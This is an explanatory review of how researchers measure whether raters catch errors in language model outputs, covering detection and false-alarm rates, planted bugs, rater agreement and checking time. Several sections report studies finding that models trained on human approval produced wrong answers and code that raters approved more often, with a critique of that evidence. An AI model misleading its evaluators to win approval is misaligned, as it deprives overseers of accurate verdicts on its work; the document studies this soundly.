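# Measuring how verifiable each part of a language model output is

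## What it means for part of an answer to be verifiable

Verifiability is how readily someone can tell whether a given part of a language model's answer is correct. These answers are often right but sometimes wrong, and the reader usually has to judge them without already knowing the correct answer. Some sentences are harder to check than others. A reader can redo arithmetic, but may need days of reading to confirm a claim about what people thought three centuries ago.

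Suppose a person asks a model about leap years and gets this reply, in which the word "bull" links to the text of the papal decree:

> 2024 was a leap year, so its first four months had 31 + 29 + 31 + 30 = 121 days. Our calendar goes back to the bull *Inter gravissimas* of 1582, in which Pope Gregory XIII removed ten days from October of that year. When Britain changed over in 1752, most villagers took little notice. This Python function tests whether a year is a leap year:
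>
> ```
> def is_leap(year):
>     return year % 4 == 0 and year % 100 != 0
> ```

A reader can check the sum by adding again. To check the fact about the bull, the reader must open the source, find the passage on October and compare it with the claim, and a reader without Latin also needs a translation. The remark about villagers has no source, so the reader must first work out what would count as evidence (diaries, parish records, the work of historians) and then find it. Most will give up without a verdict. The reader can check the function by running it. It gives the right result for 2023, 2024 and 1900 but wrongly rejects 2000, since century years divisible by 400 are leap years. A reader who tests only the first three years will approve a faulty function.

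How verifiable a part of an answer is depends on the rater (the person or model who judges it), the rater's tools, the information in front of the rater, and the time available. A change in any of these can make the same text easier or harder to check. In *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026), 19 undergraduates and three language models judged 40 answers to competition mathematics problems, sometimes with the written justification and sometimes without it. The justification raised the models' accuracy from 0.550 to 0.848. The students' accuracy fell from 0.836 to 0.809, a drop too small to mean much in a group that size. Some of the models' improvement is an artefact, since the researchers had picked the 40 items so that a model's quick verdict was wrong on half of them, but the justification still helped the models considerably and did not help the students.

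Some papers use the word differently. In the prompt for scoring claims in *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026), whether a claim is verifiable depends only on its content: it must be specific, objective and factual. The remark about villagers would probably count as verifiable, though hardly any reader could check it. *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin, 2024) calls a sentence verifiable if users can easily determine that quotes from its cited sources support it. This definition does depend on the user, but it covers only whether the sources support the sentence, and the sources can be wrong.

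### Detection and false alarms

The relation becomes a number once it is written as a probability:

> detection rate = P(rater judges the part wrong within time *t*, given that the part is wrong)

If 50 programmers each have ten minutes with the leap-year function and 30 of them report a fault, the detection rate at ten minutes is 30/50, or 60%, and the miss rate is 40%. A programmer who reports no fault by the deadline counts as approving the function, since a reader who has found nothing wrong will normally use the part. Studies differ on such conventions. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked raters how confident they were that an output was correct and counted only answers above 50% as approval, so a rater who answered exactly 50% for a wrong output was counted as having caught it. They also call the miss rate the human "false positive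 rate", because they use "positive" to mean approved.

Any such rate needs a verdict on correctness from a source other than the rater, called the gold label. For questions about long passages, Wen and colleagues took it from three to five people who had answered without a time limit. For programs, they used unit tests, short checks that run the code on a chosen input and compare the result with the expected one. Each problem had 34 tests on average. Gold labels can also be wrong. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) closely examined 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard exam questions, and found that 16 had incorrect or unphysical official answers. When the label is wrong, a rater who judges correctly is recorded as having missed an error or raised a false alarm.

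Detection by itself rewards suspicion. A rater who rejects everything detects 100% of errors and is of no use. Plain accuracy has the opposite weakness: as Zhu and colleagues point out, a rater who accepts everything scores 90% on a model that is right 90% of the time. So the detection rate needs a companion, the false alarm rate, which is the probability that the rater judges a part wrong given that it is correct. Take two raters:

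| | Detection | False alarms | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 60% | 20% | 1.10 | 0.29 |
| Rater B | 80% | 50% | 0.84 | −0.42 |

B catches more errors. A is nevertheless better at telling right from wrong, and the last two columns show how both can be true. They come from signal detection theory, which pictures each part as arousing some amount of suspicion in the rater, more on average when the part is wrong. The rater objects whenever suspicion passes a threshold. The sensitivity *d′* is the distance between the average suspicion for wrong parts and for correct parts, in units of their spread, and the criterion *c* is where the threshold sits. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the usual formulas, which in the present terms are:

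> *d′* = *z*(detection rate) − *z*(false alarm rate)
>
> *c* = −½ × [*z*(detection rate) + *z*(false alarm rate)]

Here *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle: *z*(0.5) is 0, *z*(0.6) is 0.253, *z*(0.8) is 0.842 and *z*(0.2) is −0.842. For A, *d′* is 0.253 + 0.842, about 1.10. For B, it is 0.842 − 0, about 0.84. B's negative *c* means that B objects readily, which accounts for the extra catches. The formulas assume that suspicion follows a bell curve with equal spread for wrong and correct parts. They don't work at rates of exactly 0% or 100%, so researchers have to apply a small correction in those cases.

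*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports this difference in real raters. Five language models reviewed restaurant recommendations, some of which contained an error the experimenters had planted. Each recommendation came with an account of earlier checking, which the researchers varied from none to detailed. When the customer reviews on screen did not name the restaurant they described, detection stayed at 99% to 100%, but false alarms rose from 39% with no account to 60% with a detailed one. *d′* changed little (2.42 to 2.66), while *c* fell from −0.94 to −1.59. The detection rate alone would not show the rise in false alarms. The researchers calculate that the longer account is worthwhile only if a missed error is about fifteen times as bad as a false alarm.

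### Correct, plausible, worth checking

Correctness is separate from verifiability. The sum in the leap-year answer would be just as easy to check if it had come out wrong, at 122, and the remark about villagers is hard to check even though it may well be true. Zhu and colleagues score verifiability by how often raters judge an answer correctly when they see its justification. They average this rate over four groups of answers, divided by whether the answer is right and whether a rater judged it correctly without the justification. Across seven models and five sets of questions, the more accurate models tended to get lower verifiability scores, mainly because of their wrong answers. The raters were language models that agreed only moderately with the students, so the pattern needs human confirmation.

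Plausibility is how right a part looks. The faulty function is very plausible because it is tidy and implements most of the true rule. A rater who cannot check a part can judge it only by its plausibility. Someone can be right to find a claim plausible without being able to verify it.

Whether a part is worth checking depends on what the reader will do with it. Someone building payroll software should test the function but doesn't need to check the part about the villagers. Worledge and colleagues say that filler such as "Great question!" needs no citation, and that what else to cite depends on common knowledge and users' needs. *Think Through Uncertainty* likewise scores a claim's relevance to the question separately from its verifiability.

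### Dividing an answer into parts

Code is already divided into functions, and a model can number its reasoning steps if prompted. Prose is harder to divide. Worledge and colleagues work mostly with whole sentences, but the sentence about the bull contains several claims: that the decree dates from 1582, that Gregory XIII issued it, and that it removed ten days from October. Many researchers therefore split sentences into atomic claims. *CLATTER* (2025) defines an atomic claim as a statement whose truth a rater can check against a document and which cannot be split into smaller factual units with their own truth values. *TriQua* (2026) instructs a model to first select the sentences that make specific, checkable claims about the world and then split them, keeping any "not" attached to the relation it negates.

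Splitting a sentence carelessly into claims can lose its meaning. In an example from *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), "James was born in 1998" becomes "James was born" and "1998 exists", which are both trivially true even if the date is wrong. A good split separates claims that may differ in how verifiable they are. *VeriTrail* (2025) gives the example of a company that acquired two startups in 2020 as part of its expansion into healthcare. The purchases and their purpose are separate claims, and the sentence is fully supported only if both are. A rater could probably confirm the purchases from public records, but the purpose would be harder to confirm.

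The measured error rate also depends on the size of the parts. If one of an answer's twenty claims is false, the error rate is 5% when each claim is scored separately and 100% when the answer is scored as a whole. Detection rates per claim and per answer also have different denominators, so comparing one with the other across studies is of very little use.

A verdict on the whole answer does not show where an error is. Yeadon and colleagues had three models write 237 physics solutions in numbered steps. In 24 of them, the final answer was right but the reasoning contained a genuine error, so a rater who checked only the final answer would have passed all 24. Even people who knew the subject had trouble finding the faulty step. In a pilot with six annotators and 18 solutions, pairs of annotators agreed 93.0% of the time on whether the final answer was correct and 85.9% on whether there was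 an error anywhere, but only 43.4% on which step contained the first error.

Model raters can point to a specific error in a solution that has none. When Yeadon and colleagues gave seven models a sound solution together with a false "known correct" answer, the share of sound solutions the models flagged rose by 58 percentage points, and in 82.9% of the newly flagged cases the model placed the supposed error at a step inside the reasoning. This is a good reason to record, as Chen and colleagues did, whether a rater who rejects a part also names its actual fault. In their experiment, raters named the actual fault for 98.1% of the planted errors they caught, though the evidence against each error was always on the screen.

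The wording of a question also affects how well judges agree on the answer. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (Beesetty, 2026) compared the judgments of native speakers of eleven languages with those of a model that inspected wrong answers to mathematics problems. It measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The people and the model agreed almost perfectly on whether an answer was correct (0.932) but barely at all on whether its author had noticed a needed detail and then dropped it (0.093). Giving the model the human instructions word for word raised its agreement on that point with a second group of native speakers from 0.147 to 0.636, so much of the apparent disagreement about the errors came from a difference in instructions.

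### Why the location of missed errors matters

Developers commonly train language models on human approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (the RLHF in the title of Wen and colleagues' paper), people rate a sample of outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the developers adjust the language model until its outputs get high predicted ratings. This procedure doesn't use gold labels, so training doesn't penalise errors that raters miss, and it favours a wrong version that looks better than the right one. Anyone who relies on such a model would like to know which parts of its answers can contain these errors.

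Researchers dispute how far this happens in practice. Wen and colleagues reported that raters with ten minutes per program approved 29.6% of wrong programs before such training and 47.9% after it. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reading-task training used stories cut so short that about 86% to 88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer. In the one reading set-up they re-ran, with full stories, a newer model and some other changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the human ratings, and they looked at the programming task only briefly. They agree with Wen and colleagues that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but the size of that incentive under ordinary training conditions is unknown.

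### From one missed error to a tendency

A programmer who approves the faulty leap-year function has missed one error on one occasion. Calling short functions that fail on rare inputs hard to verify is a broader claim, that errors of this kind tend to get past raters of this kind under these conditions. A single miss is weak evidence for that tendency, because even if the true detection rate were 80%, one rater in five would miss the error. Three independent raters would all miss it with probability 0.2³, or 0.008, at that rate, and with probability 0.8³, or 0.512, at a detection rate of 20%. Three misses are 64 times as likely at the lower rate, so they are fairly strong evidence that the error in this function is hard to detect. Extending the conclusion to all functions of this kind requires testing others, and defining the kind without reference to the misses so that the inference isn't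 circular.

As a shortcut, Zhu and colleagues use a single baseline verdict per answer to measure how hard the answer is to verify without its justification. This will misclassify some easy answers as hard because the rater made a mistake. When a later verdict on one of these answers is correct, they will credit the justification for an improvement that was due to chance.

Researchers can't observe a disposition directly, so they measure proxies for it. The detection rate is how often raters catch errors of a given kind. Time to verify is how long a rater takes to reach a verdict. Traceability is whether a claim leads to an identifiable source that supports it. Complexity metrics for code count things like the branches a reader has to follow. For reasoning, step depth is the length of the longest chain of earlier steps that a step depends on. Researchers can also ask people or models how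 checkable a part seems. Complexity and step depth are easy to compute because they need no rater, but for the same reason it remains an open question whether they are related to what raters catch.

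## Experiments that count how often raters catch errors

To measure how often raters miss errors, experimenters need outputs they know are wrong and raters who don't know which outputs those are. Some researchers collect mistakes a model made on its own, which they identify with an answer key or tests. Others plant errors in correct text or code. Natural mistakes are closer to what readers encounter in practice, but with planted errors the experimenter knows exactly where each one is and what it replaced.

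### Mistakes that models made by themselves

In a study presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2025, Wen and colleagues collected natural mistakes in two tasks. In the reading task, each rater saw a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), a question about it, two possible answers, and a model's argument for the answer it had chosen. The rater had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, the rater had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a competition-style problem, and could run it on their own inputs.

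Thirty-five people judged the reading task, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students from the freelancing site Upwork. Ten people, mainly students of computer science or electronic engineering, judged the programs. The researchers started with 45 readers and 20 programmers and dropped those who did badly in a practice round, including readers who agreed with whatever the model argued. A less carefully chosen group would probably have missed more errors.

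For each task, raters judged the answers a model gave to 250 questions before and after training meant to raise human approval. The researchers computed the miss rate, the share of wrong answers that raters failed to catch, only on questions the model got wrong both times. Otherwise, training that fixed obvious mistakes and left subtle ones would have raised the miss rate even if no answer had become more misleading.

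| Task | What the training rewarded | Miss rate before | Miss rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | High scores from a model of readers' verdicts | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading | High scores from a model of chatbot users' preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing the two easiest unit tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In the reading task, raters who had the passage and the trained model's argument approved about two-thirds of the wrong answers, whereas tossing a coin would have led them to approve half. The share of wrong verdicts, counting both misses and false alarms, also rose from 31.3% to 45.7% on programs, and from 42.9% to 58.5% on reading when the reward came from the model of readers' verdicts. Between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the set-up, did worse on the trained model's outputs, so the rise was not caused by a few gullible people.

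Both reading rows start from the same initial model, but one begins at 41.0% and the other at 46.7%. Miss rates depend on the set of errors as well as the raters, and the two rows cover different errors because each includes only the questions that the initial model and that row's trained model both got wrong. Chance will also have added to the gap.

The programming results also suggest how raters miss errors. In a pilot, raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. Wrong programs from the initial model typically failed the first test a rater wrote, whereas some wrong programs from the trained model passed all three to five of the rater's tests. In one pair of wrong programs, the one that raters approved passed 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests, while the one they recognized as wrong passed 58.3%. The trained model's wrong programs were also more complex on average, which may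 have led raters to test them instead of reading them.

### What the critique of the training changes

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the stories in the reading task were cut off, so the model being trained saw only about the first 482 tokens of each. The model that scored its arguments during training saw none of the story, so it could reward arguments that sounded right but not correct answers. When the critics repeated the original training, their models ended up choosing the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. A model that ignores the question when picking an answer, and is rewarded for its argument, can learn little except how to persuade.

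With full stories and a newer model, training made the answers more accurate, reversing the original result. The critics then cut the stories again but kept the newer model and their new prompts. Accuracy fell back to roughly chance, but the original pattern, in which reward rises while correctness falls, did not return. The cut stories therefore cannot be the whole explanation, and the older model or its prompts must have contributed. On programming, the critics found that about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short and that a tight length limit may have encouraged dense code, but they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect.

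The original team replied that the flawed supervision was deliberate. A hurried person cannot check a long article either, so they built a judge with the same limitation to see whether the model would learn to mislead people. They said they had not prompted, trained or rewarded it to deceive. They added that many developers also shorten long texts because they lack the computing power to train on them in full, and they accepted that where intended deception begins is debatable.

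The two sides disagree about why the miss rate rose. The critics have the better case on the reading task, because a developer who trains on complete documents has no reason to expect a rise of 24 percentage points. Wen and colleagues' own control also supports the critics, since a model rewarded for matching the gold labels gave wrong answers that misled raters far less often.

The measured miss rates remain valid despite the critique. The raters had the whole passage, and the gold labels came from an answer key and the full set of unit tests. Training on programs rewarded passing the two easiest of those tests, but a program had to pass all of them to count as correct. Raters with three minutes approved 65.1% of the wrong answers that came with those arguments, whatever led the model to write them. The rates before training, between 29.6% and 46.7%, were already high, and the disputed reward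 could not have affected them. These earlier rates are more useful for estimating how often careful people under time pressure approve a wrong answer.

### From whole answers to parts

All of these are verdicts on whole outputs. A rater who rejected a wrong answer because of a sentence that was true still counts as having caught the error, and a program that fails one test counts as wrong just like one that fails them all. The 47.9% is therefore a miss rate for whole programs, and it doesn't show which functions or lines of code the raters had trouble with. Wen and colleagues asked raters for written reasons and used them to describe how raters missed errors, but did not count how many raters had found the actual fault.

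Researchers can study smaller parts of an output by asking raters to mark the exact words that are wrong. In *Real-World Summarization* (Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood, 2025), 124 crowdworkers did this for short promotional "highlights" that a model had written from hotel descriptions. Two raters marked each of 496 highlights, labelling every error as incorrect (it contradicts the description), misleading (it takes information out of context) or non-checkable (the description doesn't contain the information).

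Schmidtová and colleagues measured the overlap between the two sets of marks with the F1 score, which combines precision (how much of what one set marks is also in the other) with recall (how much of the other set it covers):

> F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For hotels with longer descriptions, precision was 0.307 and recall 0.382, giving an F1 of 0.34. For shorter descriptions, F1 was 0.28. A score of 1 would mean identical marks. For these scores, the raters' marks only had to overlap. When the raters also had to agree on the type of error, F1 fell to about 0.20 for longer descriptions and 0.11 for shorter ones.

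Careless work explains much of the raters' disagreement about where the errors were. Only 24% of the raters passed the attention checks, one of which was a claim that a hotel in Dubai had views across the Hudson River. Experts at the company examined 60 of the marked passages and found no error in 32 of them. Raters marked more correct text as wrong when the description was long, and the researchers suspect that people marked a fact as an error when they couldn't find it quickly.

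The "non-checkable" label also describes a highlight's relation to one source text, so a claim with this label may still be verifiable in other ways. For example, a guest who has stayed at the hotel could easily check a claim about the view. Raters applied the label to 20% of highlights, but many of their marks were mistaken, so the true share may be quite different.

Better-screened raters also disagree, and how much depends on the kind of error. In *On Improving Summarization Factual Consistency from Natural Language Feedback* (2022), raters who had passed a qualification test judged whether summaries contained factual errors. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), was 0.56 for extrinsic errors, in which the summary adds information that the source lacks, and 0.19 for intrinsic errors, in which the summary garbles information in the source.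 This may be because an added fact appears nowhere in the source, while a garbled fact closely resembles one that does, so raters have to notice the difference.

Two raters can agree because both missed an error, so agreement doesn't measure how often raters catch errors. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) came closer to a detection rate by comparing crowdworkers' judgments with more careful ones that the three researchers made themselves on 300 outputs. They instructed models to answer in either a cautious, uncertain tone or an authoritative, persuasive one, and didn't show the crowdworkers these instructions. The crowdworkers recorded whether each output contained a factual error, an inconsistency with the request, or one of several other faults.

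The crowdworkers reported fewer factual errors and inconsistencies than the researchers did. The gap grew when the wording was assertive and shrank when it was cautious. The crowdworkers reported more factual errors in cautious outputs than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer, partly because cautious outputs were shorter and asserted less.

Hosking and colleagues conclude that people are less likely to spot errors in assertive text. What they compared, however, were overall error rates, and such a rate mixes catches with false alarms:

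> reported error rate = *p* × detection rate + (1 − *p*) × false alarm rate

Suppose that the true share of wrong outputs, *p*, is 20%, and that raters catch 60% of the wrong outputs and raise false alarms on 5% of the correct ones. They will report errors in 12% + 4% = 16% of outputs. If assertive wording makes them less suspicious, so that detection drops to 50% and false alarms to 2%, they will report errors in 11.6%. Their sensitivity *d′* has not fallen (it goes from 1.90 to 2.05), because they have only raised their threshold for objecting. The experiment can't distinguish such a shift from a real loss of ability. In both cases raters miss more errors in assertive text, so two claims with the same content can have different detection rates because of their tone.

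The same researchers also showed raters some outputs written for a different request. These outputs were irrelevant, but their factual accuracy did not depend on the request. The raters still reported more factual errors in them. This suggests that verdicts on specific faults are unreliable because a bad overall impression of an output affects raters' answers to every question about it.

### Errors that people planted in code

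A planted error allows a stricter test, in which a rater gets credit only for naming that error. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) ran such a test at OpenAI, described in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to write an explanation of each bug as if they had caught it in a code review. The contractors also ran a model reviewer on the altered code and were supposed to keep only bugs that it missed at least once in three attempts. The researchers did not enforce this strictly, but the bugs became noticeably harder for both models and the researchers to find.

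Other contractors, who reported a median of five years' experience with Python, then reviewed the altered code without knowing where the bugs were. They could run the code and consult manuals, and they took about fifty minutes per example, far longer than Wen and colleagues allowed. A third person, who had an explanation of the planted bug, judged whether each review mentioned the bug. People agreed more about the quality of reviews when they had such an explanation to compare against.

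The human reviewers caught far fewer of the planted bugs than either ChatGPT or CriticGPT, a model trained to write such reviews. McAleese and colleagues think this was mainly because the reviewers made fewer comments, then because they didn't know particular software libraries, and lastly because the bugs were difficult. More time and better tools evidently don't guarantee detection if the rater lacks the relevant knowledge. The researchers consider the reviewers typical of experienced contractors and think some people could outperform the models.

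The models also reported bugs that did not exist. People who saw a model's comments while reviewing code caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

The same paper also reports some evidence on natural errors. CriticGPT found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that human raters had marked as flawless, mostly in tasks that did not involve code. The miss rate cannot be calculated because the total number of errors in the data is unknown, but the finding confirms that raters in ordinary production work approve faulty answers.

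### Which kinds of planted error get caught

Later experiments planted several kinds of errors and compared how often reviewers caught each kind. The reviewers were language models, so the experiments did not test whether people find the same kinds hard to catch.

In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026), two models reviewed 55 conference papers that contained 145 planted errors. Alharbi left the evidence contradicting each error in the paper, so a careful reader could in principle detect every one. An error counted as caught only if the review identified both its location and its nature. When simply asked for a review, the models caught 12.1% of the errors. When the prompt told them to check numbers and claims against the results, they caught 22.2%. The models and errors were the same, so the instruction to check accounts for nearly half of the catches under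 the second prompt.

Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), with five kinds of error appearing once in each piece. One model, Claude Opus 4.6, reviewed the pieces under four arrangements. The table gives Song's range across those arrangements and, for Alharbi, each model's rate on text without figures under the ordinary prompt.

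| Source | Planted error | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Alharbi | Invalid statistical claim, such as "significantly" next to *p* = 0.08 | 67% (Pixtral-Large), 28% (Qwen2.5-VL) |
| Alharbi | Number that conflicts with the results, such as a 2.5× speed-up for 2.25× | 36% (Pixtral-Large), 1% (Qwen2.5-VL) |
| Alharbi | Reversed trend | 0% for both |
| Song | Factual error | 40–50% |
| Song | Internal contradiction | 31–37% |
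| Song | Missing information | 13–20% |
| Song | Wording that readers could misunderstand | 12–19% |
| Song | Content unsuited to its setting | 9–18% |

In Alharbi's results, detection falls as the evidence gets further from the error. The invalid statistical claim contradicts itself within one sentence. A reviewer must compare the abstract with a later section to catch the altered speed-up, and must work out the direction of an effect from a table to catch a reversed trend. Song's results fit this pattern less well. Catching factual errors requires knowledge from outside the text, but models have plenty of that knowledge. They know less about where a piece of code will run or who will hear a presentation.

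The order also depends on the reviewer. Pixtral-Large caught over a third of the conflicting numbers, while Qwen2.5-VL caught almost none. This difference is larger than the difference between most of Song's categories. Newer models will have different rates.

Song's figures deserve less weight than Alharbi's. Song kept no raw model output, and later excluded one of the twelve sets of reviews because 92% of its recorded findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files. The other eleven sets are unverified. A corrected version of the paper also withdraws the claim that reviewing in a fresh session reliably beats an ordinary self-review. Still, the gap between factual errors and the three hardest kinds appears under all four arrangements, and is probably too wide for the matching procedure alone to explain.

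### Why planted errors can differ from natural ones

Whoever plants the errors determines how hard they are to find, and any filtering changes the detection rate. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5 insert errors into machine-learning papers to undermine the papers' main claims. They asked each model which of its own errors were too easy, removed those, and had the same model search for the rest. GPT 5 found 726 of its 1,358 remaining errors (53%), which the researchers also discarded. More errors were lost when the researchers converted the papers to PDFs, leaving about 5% of those GPT 5 had originally written.

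Xi and colleagues tested five models on a final set of 713 errors. The best, GPT 5, located 39.1% of them within ten guesses and 9.0% with its first guess. These figures are low partly because the filter had removed the errors that models were most likely to locate. Of the surviving errors that GPT 5 had inserted itself, it located 30.9% within ten guesses, although it had missed all of them before. The conditions differed somewhat, since GPT 5 now read PDFs and the scoring was more lenient, but the result still shows that a single miss is weak evidence that a model can't locate an error. Results also varied with the model that inserted the errors. DeepSeek Reasoner, which inserted none, located 39.3% of Gemini's and 28.3% of GPT 5's.

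Collections of natural errors can have the opposite bias. McAleese and colleagues also tested reviewers on bugs that a human rater had previously noticed in ChatGPT's code, and they point out that such bugs are easier to spot because someone has already spotted them. For example, if any rater has an 80% chance of catching each of 50 easy bugs and a 20% chance of catching each of 50 hard ones, the true average detection rate is 50%. A first rater will catch about 40 of the easy bugs and 10 of the hard ones. A second rater who sees only these 50 will catch about 32 + 2 = 34 of them, or 68%. If the second rater instead sees the 50 that the first rater missed, as with Xi and colleagues' filter, they will catch about 8 + 8 = 16, or 32%.

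Wen and colleagues avoided this problem by using unit tests and an answer key to identify wrong outputs, whether or not a rater had noticed them. But nobody has an answer key for most of the prose that models write, so researchers plant errors in it instead.

Planted errors also differ from natural ones in how they fit the surrounding text, which can make them easier to catch. Someone who changes 2.25 to 2.5 in an abstract leaves the old number in the results, and a reader can notice the conflict. When a model gets a fact wrong, it may build the rest of its answer on the error, so that everything agrees and a reader can find the mistake only by checking an outside source. But an error written to fool reviewers may be subtler than anything a model would produce by accident. McAleese and colleagues found their planted bugs harder to catch and more severe on average than the ones raters had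 noticed in ordinary work.

The edit could also reveal a planted error, for instance by changing the style. McAleese and colleagues checked for this by training models to recognise altered code, and small models struggled to do so. Some insertions also turn out not to be errors. In Xi and colleagues' study, researchers examined 59 insertions by each model and judged 53 of Gemini's and 57 of GPT 5's to be valid.

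The rate at which raters catch planted errors is most useful for comparisons that keep the errors fixed, such as testing the same errors under two prompts or with two groups of raters. It could overestimate or underestimate how many of a model's natural mistakes readers will catch.

### How many raters a detection rate needs

Even with perfect gold labels and realistic errors, a detection rate from a few raters is very imprecise. Suppose that ten people check a function with a known fault and four of them find it. The observed rate *r* is 0.4 and the number of raters *n* is 10. The Wilson method, a standard way to calculate a 95% interval for a proportion, gives:

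> centre = (*r* + 3.84/2*n*) / (1 + 3.84/*n*) = 0.592 / 1.384 = 0.428
>
> half-width = 1.96 × √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + 3.84/4*n*²) / (1 + 3.84/*n*) = 0.359 / 1.384 = 0.260

The interval runs from about 17% to 69%, so the results from these ten raters don't show whether most people would catch the fault or miss it. If none of the ten had found it, the interval would still reach 28%. With 40 catches among 100 raters, the interval would narrow to between 31% and 50%. A margin of five percentage points either way would require about 370 raters.

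Comparing how verifiable two parts are takes more raters than one might expect. Suppose two functions each contain a fault that raters have about a 55% chance of catching. If ten raters check each function, the number who catch the fault will differ by three or more about 26% of the time, by chance alone. A result of four out of ten for one function and seven out of ten for the other is therefore weak evidence that the second is easier to verify. To detect a true difference between detection rates of 40% and 70% four times in five, a researcher needs around forty raters for each function.

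Wen and colleagues' sampling plan implies about 100 questions per task that both versions of the model got wrong. If each question had one independent rating, the 95% interval for the miss rate on programs would be 22% to 39% before training and 38% to 58% after it. But the ratings came from only ten programmers, and one person's verdicts tend to be similar because some people test more thoroughly than others. A common correction divides the number of ratings by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of ratings per person and *ρ* is the correlation between them. With *m* = 10 and an assumed *ρ* of 0.1, 100 ratings carry as much information as 53 independent ones, and the interval after training widens to between 35% and 61%. The researchers compared each programmer's error rate before and after training and got a *p*-value of 0.049, just under the conventional limit of 0.05.

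Those intervals are for the average over many programs, which needs only one verdict per program, but a study of individual parts needs many raters on every part. If 40 raters each spent ten minutes on each of 100 programs, the study would take 667 hours, compared with 150 hours for Wen and colleagues' entire human study.

When few raters check each part, some parts will look hard to verify only by chance. If 100 faulty functions each have a true detection rate of 50%, and ten raters check each one, the probability that two or fewer of them catch a given fault is 56/1024, or about 5.5%. On average, five or six of the functions will therefore show detection rates of 20% or less. If a researcher selects these as hard to verify and gives them to new raters, about half of those raters will catch the fault.

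## Studies that time the checking

A detection rate measures how many raters caught an error, but not how much work it took them. Suppose 80% of raters catch the fault in each of two functions, taking one minute on the first and half an hour on the second. Time to verify shows that the first is easier to check. Few readers would spend half an hour on the second.

### Timing a sentence against its sources

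Worledge and colleagues define time to verify as the wall-clock time a person takes to decide whether the sources cited with a sentence support everything in it. Their annotators judged one sentence at a time, with the cited sources beside it and the relevant quotes highlighted. The timer started when the sentence appeared and stopped when the annotator submitted a yes or no. For the sentence about the papal bull in the leap-year answer, the measured time would include comparing the claim with the highlighted passage, but not opening the decree, searching it or finding a translation, so a reader who has to do those things will need much longer.

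The researchers wanted to know how this time changes as an answer moves away from the wording of its sources. They defined five kinds of output and built a system for each. They also tested Google's Gemini chatbot and GPT-4 answering without sources, with a Google tool adding citations to GPT-4's answers afterwards. The last column of the table is calculated from their counts of sentences not fully supported by their citations.

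| System | What it does with the sources | Words per answer | Citations per cited sentence | Sentences fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive | Lists passages from them | 236 | – | – |
| Quoted | Joins word-for-word quotes into an answer | 57 | 1.19 | 90% |
| Paraphrased | Rewords the quotes and keeps all their information | 60 | 1.33 | 89% |
| Entailed | Drops details and draws conclusions, but adds no claims | 33 | 1.90 | 85% |
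| Abstractive | May add claims that the sources lack | 38 | 1.75 | 76% |
| GPT-4, citations added later | May add claims that the sources lack | 34 | 3.14 | 43% |
| Gemini | Undisclosed | 48 | 1.00 | 17% |

The 480 questions came from four sets: ordinary Google searches, similar searches with a request to explain the answer to a third-grader, questions that require combining facts from several sources, and requests for medical advice. For each question, the first five systems worked from the same source quotes, so differences between them come from how each used the quotes. Thirty-one screened workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk checked the outputs. No worker checked two versions of the same question, because the second check would have gone faster.

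People read at different speeds, so the main results use relative time. The researchers divided each time by the same annotator's average for quoted sentences. If one annotator averages 20 seconds on quoted sentences and takes 30 on a paraphrased one, the relative time is 1.5. If another averages 40 seconds and takes 56, it is 1.4. Relative time also helps when annotators speed up with practice. Only 14 of the original annotators returned about a month later to check GPT-4 and Gemini, so the researchers had them check quoted sentences again to get a fresh baseline. Relative time doesn't show how many seconds checking takes, but the researchers also recorded absolute times, which rose with abstraction too.

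Rewording the quotes added over 40% to the checking time. Sentences from GPT-4 with citations added later took about three times as long to check as quoted ones. The share of properly cited sentences fell by up to half, while perceived utility rose by up to 200%. Annotators rated utility from 1 to 3, and a 200% rise on that scale would take the average from the lowest possible mark to the highest. The researchers presumably rescaled the marks first. The ratings also reflect how useful an answer seemed to people who often couldn't tell whether it was correct.

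One example shows why the more useful answers take longer to check. The question is whether the directors of two films come from the same country. The quoted answer gives four quotes about the films and their directors and leaves the reader to draw the conclusion. The entailed answer begins with "No" and names both directors and their nationalities in one sentence with three citations. To check it, an annotator has to read three passages and then confirm that the conclusion follows.

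Checking times rose with abstraction even among sentences that their citations fully supported. Poor support therefore can't fully explain the longer times, although annotators took longer over unsupported sentences and the more abstractive systems produced more of them. The number of citations may account for much of GPT-4's result but not Gemini's, since Gemini gave at most one citation per sentence and its sentences still took longer to check than those of the five purpose-built systems.

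Quotes had an advantage partly because the instructions told annotators they could trust every quotation to match its source word for word. They only had to check that the quote was not taken out of context. Readers of an ordinary chatbot would also have to compare the wording, since models sometimes invent quotes.

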